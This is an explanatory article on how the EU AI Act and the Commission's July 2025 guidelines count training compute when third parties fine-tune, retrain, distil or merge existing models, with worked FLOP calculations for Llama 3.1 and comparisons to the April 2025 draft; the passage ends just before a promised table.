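# How AI laws count the compute used to fine-tune and modify existing models

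## What training compute is and how a modification adds to it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Several jurisdictions use it to decide which developers must test their models for dangerous abilities, report incidents or file documents with a regulator. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication. These laws always use the term for a count of operations, though engineers use nearly the same abbreviation for a chip's speed in operations per second.

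Training compute tends to rise with a model's abilities and its developer's budget, and the developer can calculate it before releasing the model. For these reasons, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends using compute to identify the most advanced models. Compute also combines a model's size and the amount of its training data into one number. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cite this advantage but acknowledge that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

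Training compute is simple to count when one company trains one model from scratch, but many models are built by training an existing model further. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama 3.1 and continue training them on their own machines. Someone who does this without acting for the original developer is a downstream modifier. The model they start from is the original model, and any change they make to its weights is a modification. The modifier's operations add to the very large number the original developer has already used, so a law that sets a compute threshold needs a rule for combining the two.

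### Two ways to estimate it

A language model reads text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It processes each token by multiplying it through a very large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters or weights, and training consists of adjusting them. The standard estimate for this is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the reasoning behind it. In the forward pass, when the model reads a token and predicts the next one, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the pass costs two operations per weight. The backward pass traces the error in that prediction back through the model and costs about twice as much. *CWM* (2025), a paper on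 an open-weight coding model, explains why: each layer needs a gradient (a measure of how the error would change) for its inputs and another for its weights. The first carries the error signal back to the layer before, and the second determines how the weights should move. Prediction, error signal and weight gradients cost two operations each, which makes six.

In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, P is the number of active parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists a model called Trinity Large that has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion of them per token. Training it on 17 trillion tokens therefore comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, whereas counting all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25. D includes repeated tokens. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model went through 61 billion tokens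 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

The formula leaves out most of the compute used for attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the ones before it. This compute grows with the length of the text. The attention formula in *CWM*, applied to the dimensions of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, adds about 4 percent when training texts are 8,000 tokens long and about 67 percent when they are 131,000 tokens long. Only about 5 percent of that model's training used the very long texts, so the simple estimate is close. Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. The formula would underestimate compute by much more if a modifier trained only on long documents.

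The other estimate starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the time they run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips reach. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a configuration of 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips at 41 percent utilisation. Each chip has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, so the cluster performed about 6.6 × 10^18 operations per second. At that rate, 3.8 × 10^25 operations take about 66 days. This second formula suits someone who has the machine logs, while the first is better for someone who knows the model and the dataset.

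### Kinds of modification

Full fine-tuning continues the training of every weight, usually on a small and specialised dataset. It takes the same six operations per parameter and token as the original training, so for a given model the total depends on the size of the dataset and the number of passes through it. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026), three passes over 46,000 examples took 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP on a model of about seven billion parameters. A variant called preference tuning trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. It usually needs a frozen reference copy of the model to process the same tokens, which raises the six operations to about eight. Erben and colleagues calculate that such a run on Tülu 405B, an adaptation of Llama 3.1, takes roughly 5 × 10^20 FLOP for 150 million tokens.

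Continued pretraining also takes six operations per parameter per token. Like the original training, it has the model predict the next token, but it uses much more text than fine-tuning usually does. Meta put Llama 3.1 through a stage like this so that it could handle longer texts. Other developers use continued pretraining to add a language or a technical field, which takes more than a few thousand examples.

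Reinforcement learning uses compute differently because the model generates its own training data. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts two operations per parameter per token to generate an attempt, six to train on it, and two more if a reference copy of the model must also process it, for a total of eight or ten. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also counts ten, or twelve if the software runs one more forward pass.

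These figures assume that the model trains on everything it generates, but often it does not. In the runs behind *Divergent Paths* (2026), which trained an eight-billion-parameter model to act as an agent, generation took 89 percent of the operations and training 11 percent. Those shares imply that the model processed about 24 tokens during generation for each token it trained on. Generation's share was this high partly because the method discards any group of attempts that all received the same score, since such a group doesn't show which attempt was better. A rule that left out generation would miss most of the compute in such a run.

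The amount of compute used for reinforcement learning also varies widely. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts the reinforcement learning of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20 percent of the compute used to pretrain its base model. It puts the figure for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning at under 0.01 percent of its base model's pretraining compute. Both models date from the first half of 2025, when developers were only starting to scale up this stage.

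Merging combines the weights of two or more models with the same architecture, without any training. The simplest method is to average the weights. For two models with 405 billion parameters each, this takes a few operations per parameter, or on the order of 10^12 in total, which a single modern chip could in principle do in well under a second. Any significant compute behind a merged model was used by earlier developers to train the original models, and a law has to specify how much of it counts.

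### Why adapters save memory more than operations

Many modifiers leave the original weights unchanged and use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a technique that Hu, Shen and colleagues developed at Microsoft and described in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes each large weight matrix, adds to it the product of two thin matrices, and trains only the thin matrices. A square matrix with 16,384 rows, the width of the largest Llama 3.1 model, holds 268 million weights. An adapter of rank 16, whose thin matrices have a short side of 16 numbers, holds about 524,000, so the number of weights trained for that matrix falls by a factor of 512.

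The number of operations falls by a third. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, from an American AI company, goes through the steps for a matrix with d rows and d columns, counting in multiply-adds (one multiplication plus one addition):

- The forward pass sends the token through the whole of W, frozen or not, and costs d².
- The error signal has to travel back through the whole of W to reach the layers before it, which costs another d².
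- Full fine-tuning then computes a gradient for every weight in W, for a third d². With an adapter this step drops out.

The two thin matrices need their own forward and backward passes, which add 6dr for an adapter of rank r. The total is 2d² + 6dr instead of 3d², which in the example above is 66.9 percent of the compute for full fine-tuning. In terms of the first formula, a frozen parameter takes about four operations per token, compared with six for a trained one.

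Adapters reduce memory use proportionally more than computation. For each weight, full fine-tuning has to store the weight itself, its gradient and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps, often at higher precision. An adapter needs gradients and averages only for its own small matrices. When Hu and colleagues adapted GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, memory use fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, while the time per token fell by only a quarter. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) cites a comparison on a seven-billion-parameter model in which full fine-tuning needed about 60 gigabytes and LoRA about 23, little enough for one 24-gigabyte consumer graphics card.

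Adapters may not save a full third of the compute over a whole training run. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) trained a small model to the same level with adapters and with full fine-tuning. It found that adapters used 95 percent of the compute of full fine-tuning at rank 8 and 85 percent at rank 64, because they needed more training steps. This result rests on one run per setting. Thinking Machines tested a wider range of models and found that adapters learned as much per example as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, which would preserve the full saving. Either way, adapters have a modest effect on a compute count, but they have increased the number of people who own hardware that can fine-tune a model.

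### A worked example

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which means that all of its 405 billion parameters work on every token. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

which is also the figure that Meta reports. Suppose a downstream modifier fine-tunes all of its weights on 1 billion tokens, several times the size of the Tülu preference run. That costs

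6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^9) ≈ 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP

or 0.006 percent of the original. Meta's cluster would have finished the job in about six minutes. To reach one third of the original compute, the line at which the European guidelines treat a modifier as the provider of a new model, the modifier would need about 5.2 trillion tokens. Meta used 1.8 trillion for the whole of Llama 2.

The model's size drops out of this comparison. Writing D(mod) for the tokens of the modification and D(orig) for those of the original training,

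C(mod) / C(orig) = (6 × P × D(mod)) / (6 × P × D(orig)) = D(mod) / D(orig)

If fine-tuning updates all of a dense model's parameters and uses texts of similar length to those in the original training, the ratio of fine-tuning compute to original compute equals the ratio of tokens. Meta's eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was also trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on 1 billion tokens takes about a fiftieth of the operations needed to fine-tune the 405B model on the same number of tokens, but nearly the same fraction of the model's original compute.

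Other kinds of modification shift the ratio by a constant factor. For Llama 3.1 405B the formulas give:

| Modification | FLOP per parameter and token | Compute for 1 billion tokens | Share of original | Tokens needed to reach one third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning or continued pretraining | 6 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 0.006% | 5.2 trillion |
| Low-rank adapter | about 4 | 1.6 × 10^21 | 0.004% | 7.8 trillion |
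| Reinforcement learning, no reference copy | 8 | 3.2 × 10^21 | 0.009% | 3.9 trillion |
| Reinforcement learning with reference copy | 10 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 0.011% | 3.1 trillion |

Compute per token varies by a factor of two and a half across the methods in the table. The number of tokens varies far more. The Tülu run used 150 million, while Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 generated about 2 trillion during its reinforcement learning. Whether a modification crosses a legal threshold therefore depends far more on how much data goes through the model than on the technique.

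### Four ways a law can count

A law can treat the modifier's 2.4 × 10^21 operations in four ways.

- Under a relative threshold, duties begin when the compute of the modification passes a fraction of the original model's training compute, such as one third or 25 percent.
- Under a fixed threshold, they begin when the modification alone passes a stated number of operations, such as 3 × 10^25, whatever the original model cost.
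- A running total adds the modification to the compute of the original training, so that the small job on Llama 3.1 405B comes out at just over 3.8 × 10^25.
- A per-run count takes each training run separately, so that ten such jobs in a row remain ten figures of 2.4 × 10^21.

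## The European Union's one-third rule

Under the European Union's relative threshold, a downstream modifier takes on the duties of a provider when the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. This fraction comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025), not from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The Commission enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

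The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act classes the most capable general-purpose models as systemic-risk models, and presumes that any trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belong to this group. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it and follow copyright law. Providers of systemic-risk models also have to test for serious risks and reduce them.

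### The legal test and the compute line

The articles of the Act place these duties on providers, but they do not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes one. Two recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, come closest. Under recital 97, general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", and under recital 109, the duties should then cover only the modification. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, point out that recital 109 could mean either that only the original provider has duties when it modifies its own model, or that anyone who modifies a model can become a provider. They find the second reading much more convincing because the original provider often knows nothing about other people's fine-tuning, and because the recital refers to duties along a chain of companies, which would be pointless if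 it covered only one. Under the first reading, another company could also fine-tune a systemic-risk model on hate speech and nobody would have to assess the result.

The European Commission takes the second reading too. Under its guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider in these steps:

1. The modifier is someone other than the original provider and does not act on its behalf.
2. The modifier places the modified model on the EU market, whether for payment or free of charge. Offering it for download counts, and so does running it internally if a service to customers depends on it. AI systems made exclusively for military use fall outside the Act.
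3. The modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.
4. The Commission takes it as a sign of significant change that the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute.
5. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it, a substitute applies. For a systemic-risk model the line is one third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For any other general-purpose model it is one third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

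The legal test is whether a modification significantly changes the model, and the Commission bases this test on EU product law. Its Blue Guide, a handbook on product rules, allows regulators to treat a product as new after "important changes or overhauls" to its performance, purpose or type. The Commission calls the one-third compute threshold only an "indicative criterion" for such a change. In principle, a modifier could exceed the threshold without changing the model much, or change the model a great deal with far less compute. The guidelines expressly allow exceptions in both directions for the 10^23 threshold. They include no such statement for the one-third threshold, although they call for a case-by-case assessment throughout. The Commission is more definite in a short set of questions and answers on the guidelines. It writes that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances"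 and gives only one such circumstance, which is passing the one-third threshold.

Hacker and Holweg would keep a compute threshold but add a check of the modification's foreseeable consequences. A modifier below the threshold would still become a provider if the check revealed major risks, so the rule would also cover small but dangerous modifications. Fine-tuning on hate speech would fail the check, while fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would usually pass. Every modifier would have to assess its own risks, so fewer could determine their legal position from a compute calculation alone.

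### Why the line depends on the original model

The European Commission expects a modification of this size to change a model enough to justify new duties. Regulators and companies that build on the model may need to know how its properties have changed. A training run this large probably also uses a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. If the original is a systemic-risk model, its provider cannot reasonably have foreseen how so much further training by someone else would alter the risks. The guidelines cite no measurements showing that these effects begin at one third rather than at a tenth or a half.

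The argument for a relative threshold is stronger. With a fixed threshold, people who modify large models could use much less data before reaching it, because training a larger model on the same data takes more operations. With a relative threshold, the number of parameters cancels out, as it did for the two Llama 3.1 models. The Commission says it aims to treat models equally whatever their size.

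The more tokens the original model was trained on, the more tokens of further training the one-third rule allows. Of two unnamed models in the guidelines' annex, one has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and the other has 2.5 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion. One third of their training compute is 4.3 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^22 FLOP, respectively. These thresholds are fairly close, but the first allows 12 trillion tokens of further training and the second only 4 trillion. A developer that trains a small model for unusually long therefore lets later modifiers train it further before they reach the threshold, whether or not the extra training has made the model harder to change.

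The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking". It expects more modifiers to become providers as they use more compute, and it does not rule out changing its approach.

### The original provider's own later versions

The one-third threshold does not apply to the original provider. In the European Commission's view, a model's lifecycle starts with its large pretraining run, the training on a large amount of data that builds its general capabilities. Anything the provider does to the model after the start of that run, or has someone else do on its behalf, is part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release. A provider could add half as much compute again and sell the result under a new name, and it would still be the same model under the Act.

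The European Commission explains this choice in the FAQ on its AI Act help site. Developers often make small changes after release, and they also market heavily retrained versions as new models. The Commission has not found a good way to tell which changes should create a new model. For now, it treats all versions that one provider derives from the same pretraining run as one model, to provide legal certainty. Outsiders may be unable to tell which releases count as new models, because that can depend on unpublished training details.

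The original provider's duties continue through the model's whole lifecycle. It has to keep the documentation up to date and, for a systemic-risk model, keep assessing and reducing the risks. It also has to keep a running total of the model's training compute, and if later training takes that total past 10^25 FLOP, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. Anyone else who modifies the model is subject to a relative threshold instead.

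The same-model rule also affects deadlines. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), a law firm analysis, noted that the guidelines only partly resolved whether later modifications could end this grace period. The European Commission has since confirmed that the grace period can still cover new versions descended from these models. A downstream modifier who passes the one-third threshold probably cannot use the grace period, because they are placing a different model on the market, but the guidelines do not address this.

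### Fine-tuning through an API

It can be unclear who has modified a model when a customer fine-tunes it through an API, an interface that connects the customer's software to the developer's servers. Many developers offer this option while keeping their weights private. The customer supplies the training examples and pays for the run, but the developer's machines carry out the training and usually store the new weights.

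If the developer counts as the modifier, the fine-tuned version is part of the developer's existing model and the one-third threshold is irrelevant. If the customer counts as the modifier, the threshold applies to the customer. The European Commission wants this assessed case by case, and adds in a footnote that control over the weights may be an important factor. This suggests that the modifier is the developer in the usual API arrangement, but the downloader when someone downloads an open-weight model and trains it on their own machines. The footnote does not make control over the weights a rule, however, and a customer who chooses all the data and decides what the model should learn has a large influence on the result without holding the weights.

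A company that has a model developed for it and places it on the market under its own name is the provider, even if a contractor runs the training. The European Commission looks at whose authority the training took place under, and it can consider contracts in deciding this. A specialist firm that fine-tunes Llama for Meta would be acting on Meta's behalf, so its work would count as part of Meta's model. If the firm did the same work for a bank that then released the model under its own name, the bank would be the downstream modifier.

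### What a modifier has to do

A modifier who becomes a provider has the ordinary duties of a provider of a general-purpose model, but only for the modification. The European Commission lists them as follows:

- technical documentation of the changes, which the modifier must give to the AI Office (the Commission's enforcement unit for these rules) on request
- information about the changes for companies that build the model into their own products
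- a copyright policy for the data used in the modification
- a public summary of that data
- an authorised representative in the EU, if the modifier is based elsewhere

A modifier who releases the weights under a free and open-source licence, without charging for the model, can be exempt from the two documentation duties and from having to appoint a representative. The modifier must still have a copyright policy and a data summary. The exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models.

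If someone modifies a systemic-risk model enough to become its provider, the modified model also counts as a systemic-risk model, because the Commission presumes that its capabilities are on the level of the most advanced models. The modifier then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The modifier must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. The notification has to state the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how it was estimated. Providers submit it through EU SEND, a secure platform described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

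Recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to the modification, but it is less clear how this limit applies to systemic risk. The guidelines apply it to the documentation, the copyright policy and the data summary, while for systemic-risk models they simply require the modifier to comply with the relevant duties. Those duties concern the behaviour of the whole model, and a modifier could hardly test whether new training has made a model better at writing malicious software, for example, without testing the modified model itself. The more natural reading is therefore that the modifier must do a full assessment, although it could presumably use any results the original provider has shared.

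A modifier can contest the inherited status by submitting evidence with its notification that the model does not match the most advanced models, for example because the new training made it much narrower. The modifier must prove this, and the duties apply while the European Commission considers the case. The Commission does not accept safeguards as an argument because, in its view, a model with good safeguards still has systemic risks that someone must manage.

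Below one third, the modifier normally has none of these duties. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the law firm Orrick infers that the original provider then remains responsible, even though it did not make the changes. Orrick sees an exception if the modifier places the model on the market under its own name or trademark. Hacker and Holweg reach a similar conclusion by analogy with the Act's rule on high-risk systems, under which a company that puts its name on someone else's system becomes the provider. They would apply this even to a company that only names its employees' chatbot after itself, but not to one that uses an invented name like "UnicornGPT". If they are right, many companies far below one third could become providers through branding alone, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

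### When the original figure is unknown

Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. For a modifier who knows this figure, the threshold is one third of it, or 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. For a modifier who doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is one third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Full fine-tuning of a model this size would reach the first threshold at about 5.2 trillion tokens and the second at about 1.4 trillion. The same modification of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore make the modifier a provider in the second case but not in the first.

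Meta has published the compute used to train Llama 3.1, so modifiers of that model have to use the higher threshold. Other developers publish less. The European Commission's summary of the documentation duties lists computational resources among the things a provider must document for the authorities, but not among those it must give to downstream companies. A downstream modifier may therefore have to work out the figure from the number of parameters and training tokens. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, but only the developer knows for certain how many tokens the model was trained on.

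The substitute is usually stricter than the real line, because it is calculated as if the original model had only just reached the compute threshold for its class. The gap can be much larger for models without systemic-risk status. For an original of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, one third is 2.7 × 10^24, but the substitute is 3.3 × 10^22, which is 80 times lower. Modifiers have a strong reason to find the original figure or make a defensible estimate. The substitute can also be too lenient, since the Commission may designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic-risk model based on its capabilities or impact. If such a model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, one third would be 1.7 × 10^24, but a modifier who did not know the figure could use twice as much.

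### What changed after the April 2025 draft

The European Commission first proposed a different one-third rule. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), open for comment from 22 April to 22 May 2025, used one third of the legal thresholds instead of one third of the original model's compute, so the limits were fixed amounts of compute. The draft placed the general-purpose threshold at 10^22 FLOP, so a modifier would have taken on the general duties at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. For systemic-risk models, the additional duties would have begun at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

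If the modification threshold had been one third of 10^22, full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B on 1.4 billion tokens would have triggered the general duties. The eight-billion-parameter version would have needed about 69 billion tokens. Under the July text, the limit is about 5 trillion tokens for each model, so the threshold for the larger one rose almost 4,000-fold. Most of that increase came from making the threshold relative to the original model's training compute. The rest came from raising the general-purpose threshold from 10^22 to 10^23. The European Commission explained that several of the small models behind the earlier number were research projects by non-commercial groups, which it did not consider representative.

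The draft also added the original model's compute to the compute used for the modification. If the original was not a systemic-risk model but the total exceeded 10^25 FLOP, the modifier would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model. This applied only if the modifier knew the original model's compute or could reasonably be expected to know it. The table compares the thresholds for three original models, with the Commission's rounded fractions written as 3.3.

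| Compute of original model | July 2025, figure known | July 2025, figure unknown | April draft, general duties | April draft, systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^21 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 8 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^24 |
| 1.8 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^21 | 9.8 × 10^24 |

The final July guidelines omit two other parts of the draft. The European Commission had proposed that an original provider could create a distinct model by modifying its own, under the same fixed thresholds that applied to everyone else. The guidelines replaced this with the same-model rule. The draft had also stated explicitly that a modifier's systemic-risk duties were not limited to the modification, and that the modifier should assess the modified model anew.

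### A total above 10^25 with a modification below one third

Dropping the running total matters for original models just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it with 30 percent of that amount, or 2.4 × 10^24. The total, 1.04 × 10^25, is above the threshold, but the modification is below one third of the original compute, which is about 2.7 × 10^24. Under the April draft, the modifier would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model, assuming it knew how much compute was used to train the original.

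The July guidelines settle some of this case. The modification does not meet the one-third criterion, and the rule on inherited status does not apply because the original was not a systemic-risk model. But the annex requires developers who start from existing weights to include the compute behind those weights in the cumulative total. Counted this way, the modified model took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Act presumes that such a model has the capabilities of a systemic-risk model.

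It is unclear from the guidelines who, if anyone, has to assess the modified version. The original provider neither made nor commissioned the modification, so the modified version is not part of that provider's model. The modifier does not count as a provider unless the modification caused a significant change. The Commission could argue that crossing 10^25 is itself a significant change in systemic risk, since the compute line is only indicative. The modifier could reply that the Commission proposed a rule for exactly this situation and then left it out, with no reason given in the guidelines. The modifier has the better argument on the guidelines' wording, but the Commission could decide otherwise in an individual case.

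When the European Commission proposed the running total, it reasoned that the modifier could not rely on an earlier systemic-risk assessment, because the original model was below the threshold and nobody would have assessed it. Hacker and Holweg, commenting on the draft, supported the rule because it would stop companies from avoiding the duties by dividing development among several firms. Without the rule, companies may be able to avoid the duties this way. If each firm treats the model it receives as the original, three firms in a row could each add 30 percent and bring the total from 8 × 10^24 to about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP without any of them passing one third. The guidelines do not specify whether a later modifier should measure against the model it received or against the first model in the chain.

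For a single modification, the gap is limited to original models trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because anyone who starts lower has to add more than one third to reach the threshold. Adding that much makes the modifier a provider under the one-third rule, and the presumption at 10^25 then applies to the modified model. If the original provider instead added the same 30 percent itself, it would have to notify the Commission. If the downstream modifier did not know the original figure and could not estimate it, the substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP would apply, and the modification would use about 70 times that amount.

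### Legal force and fines

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A court could choose another fraction, reject a compute threshold for modifiers, or decide that a small modification with serious consequences also makes the modifier a provider. Until a court rules, the European Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that ignores the one-third threshold risks a dispute with the Commission. The Commission can also amend or withdraw the guidelines without new legislation.

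As of May 2026, the European Commission's page for the guidelines showed no revision. In April 2026, the Commission's longer list of frequently asked questions still gave the same one-third criterion and both substitutes. The July 2025 publication was formally a draft. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission planned to adopt it once translations into all EU languages were ready.

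The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order changes and have a model recalled from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a small company that modifies a large model, the limit is therefore €15 million. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a report on the frequently asked questions, describes a gradual approach in which the AI Office first holds technical discussions with companies and uses its formal powers if those fail.

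## Which operations count, and how the figure is estimated and checked

The one-third rule compares two amounts of training compute, so the result depends on which operations each amount includes. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines defines "training compute" in two ways. For a systemic-risk model, it means the cumulative count, which is all the compute used to train the model. For any other general-purpose model, it means a direct count, limited to compute "directly contributing to parameter updates".

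The cumulative count comes from recital 111 of the AI Act, which includes activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Providers must also use the cumulative count to determine whether a model has systemic-risk status. If a model's direct count is 8 × 10^24 FLOP and its cumulative count is 1.1 × 10^25, the Act presumes it is a systemic-risk model.

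The guidelines define the training compute of a model but not of a modification. Comparing the two amounts only makes sense if both cover the same operations, so which count applies presumably depends on the class of the original model. A modifier of Llama 3.1 405B would then use the cumulative count, and a modifier of the 8B version would use the direct count. The two counts differ little for ordinary fine-tuning, but they can differ greatly when the modifier generates its own training data.

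### What goes into the cumulative count

Generating 1 billion tokens with Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8.1 × 10^20 FLOP. This is a third of the compute needed to fine-tune the model on 1 billion tokens, because generation needs only the forward pass.

If a model trains on synthetic text that is not publicly accessible, the provider must count the forward passes that generated the text, whether they were run on the same model or another one. Discarded samples count too. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and all 100 count because the developer needed them to find the 10. A modifier who generates 10 billion tokens with Llama 3.1 405B and trains that model on the best 1 billion therefore counts 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP for generation and 2.4 × 10^21 for training.

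The compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count, though the compute used to train on it does, because developers may be unable to distinguish such data from other public text. This is reasonable for a dataset downloaded from the web. But the exclusion as written also covers data that a modifier generates and then publishes, so the modifier in the example could reduce its count by more than three quarters by publishing everything it generated.

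The rule has no exception for data from someone else's model. A modifier who buys text from a closed model would have to estimate the compute for forward passes of a model whose size is secret. Erben and colleagues recommended leaving out all synthetic data that other developers could reuse, since human-written text can be reused in the same way. Their example is UltraFeedback, a dataset built with 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. They acknowledged that recital 111 supports counting such data, and the Commission followed the recital.

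The Commission's annex does not mention reinforcement learning by name. In a cumulative count, the model's attempts at a task are unpublished synthetic data, so generating them counts even if the modifier discards most of them. It is less clear whether a direct count includes generation, because generating an attempt changes no weights but the later update depends on it. Erben and colleagues propose a test that is not in the annex, which would include generation whenever the training data depends on the model's current state. They apply it to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017 that learned by playing against itself. Choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it about 10^11, so a count that left out choosing moves would miss more than 99 percent of the compute.

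**Distillation.** In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a parent model, which is usually larger. The compute used to train the parent does not count toward the student's total. If it did, an eight-billion-parameter student of Llama 3.1 405B would start with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and pass the systemic-risk threshold however little it learned. The compute used to run the parent does count if the text it generates is unpublished, under the rule on synthetic data. Generating 1 billion tokens with the 405B model takes 8.1 × 10^20 FLOP, while training the student on them takes 4.8 × 10^19.

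The Commission also excludes the training of reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Training an eight-billion-parameter reward model on 1 billion tokens takes 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP, none of which counts. Using it to score 10 billion tokens takes 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP, which probably counts under the general rule because scoring is not on the list of exclusions. The Commission gives no reason for excluding the training of parents and reward models, but Erben and colleagues offer one for helper models in general: nobody can reliably measure how much of their training compute turns into better capabilities in the main model.

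Merging models takes almost no compute, so the Commission counts the compute used to train the merged weights. Suppose two companies each fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B on 1 billion tokens and a third company averages the resulting weights. Adding the two models' full totals gives 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but this counts Meta's original training twice. Erben and colleagues would count the original training once and add the compute from each fine-tuning run, for a total just over 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The annex does not address merged models that share an original, but counting the same operations twice would be hard to justify.

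Merging two separately trained models poses a bigger problem for the one-third rule, because it is unclear whether the second model's compute was "used for the modification". If it was, and each model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the modification equals 100 percent of the original model's compute. Whoever does the merge then becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model through a calculation that takes about a second. If the second model's compute does not count, merging alone can never reach one third. The annex adds that compute to the merged model's total without settling this question.

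When a developer builds a new model from several existing ones, for example by combining them in a mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues would count only the compute of the component that used the most. Ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would then make a model of 10^25 FLOP, not 10^26. The Commission's rule counts the compute of all the components. Erben and colleagues concede that developers could use their more lenient approach to hide compute.

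**Experiments, tests and repeated work.** Evaluations do not count because they measure a model without improving it. Testing Llama 3.1 405B on 100 million tokens would otherwise add 8.1 × 10^19 FLOP. Research does not count either if its only benefit is what people learn from it. A modifier who trains the same model in five trial runs of 1 billion tokens each, discards the results and restarts from the original weights can leave out 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

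Failed experiments in synthetic data are excluded too. A modifier who generates 10 billion tokens counts the full 8.1 × 10^21 operations if it keeps 1 percent of them, but counts nothing if it rejects them all as a failed experiment. The last exclusion covers calculations repeated to save memory. Developers can delete intermediate results of the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. This can add up to two operations to the usual six per parameter and token, but only the six count.

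### How generated data changes the result

Suppose a modifier keeps a fraction k of the tokens that a model generates and trains the same model on them once. For each token kept, the compute is

(6 + 2/k) × P

where P is the number of parameters. The six is for training and the 2/k for generation, since the modifier has to generate 1/k tokens to keep one. If the modifier keeps a tenth, the total is 26 operations instead of six, so it reaches one third of the original compute with less than a quarter of the training data.

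The table applies this to a modifier who generates 15 trillion tokens with Llama 3.1 405B and trains it on the best 1.5 trillion.

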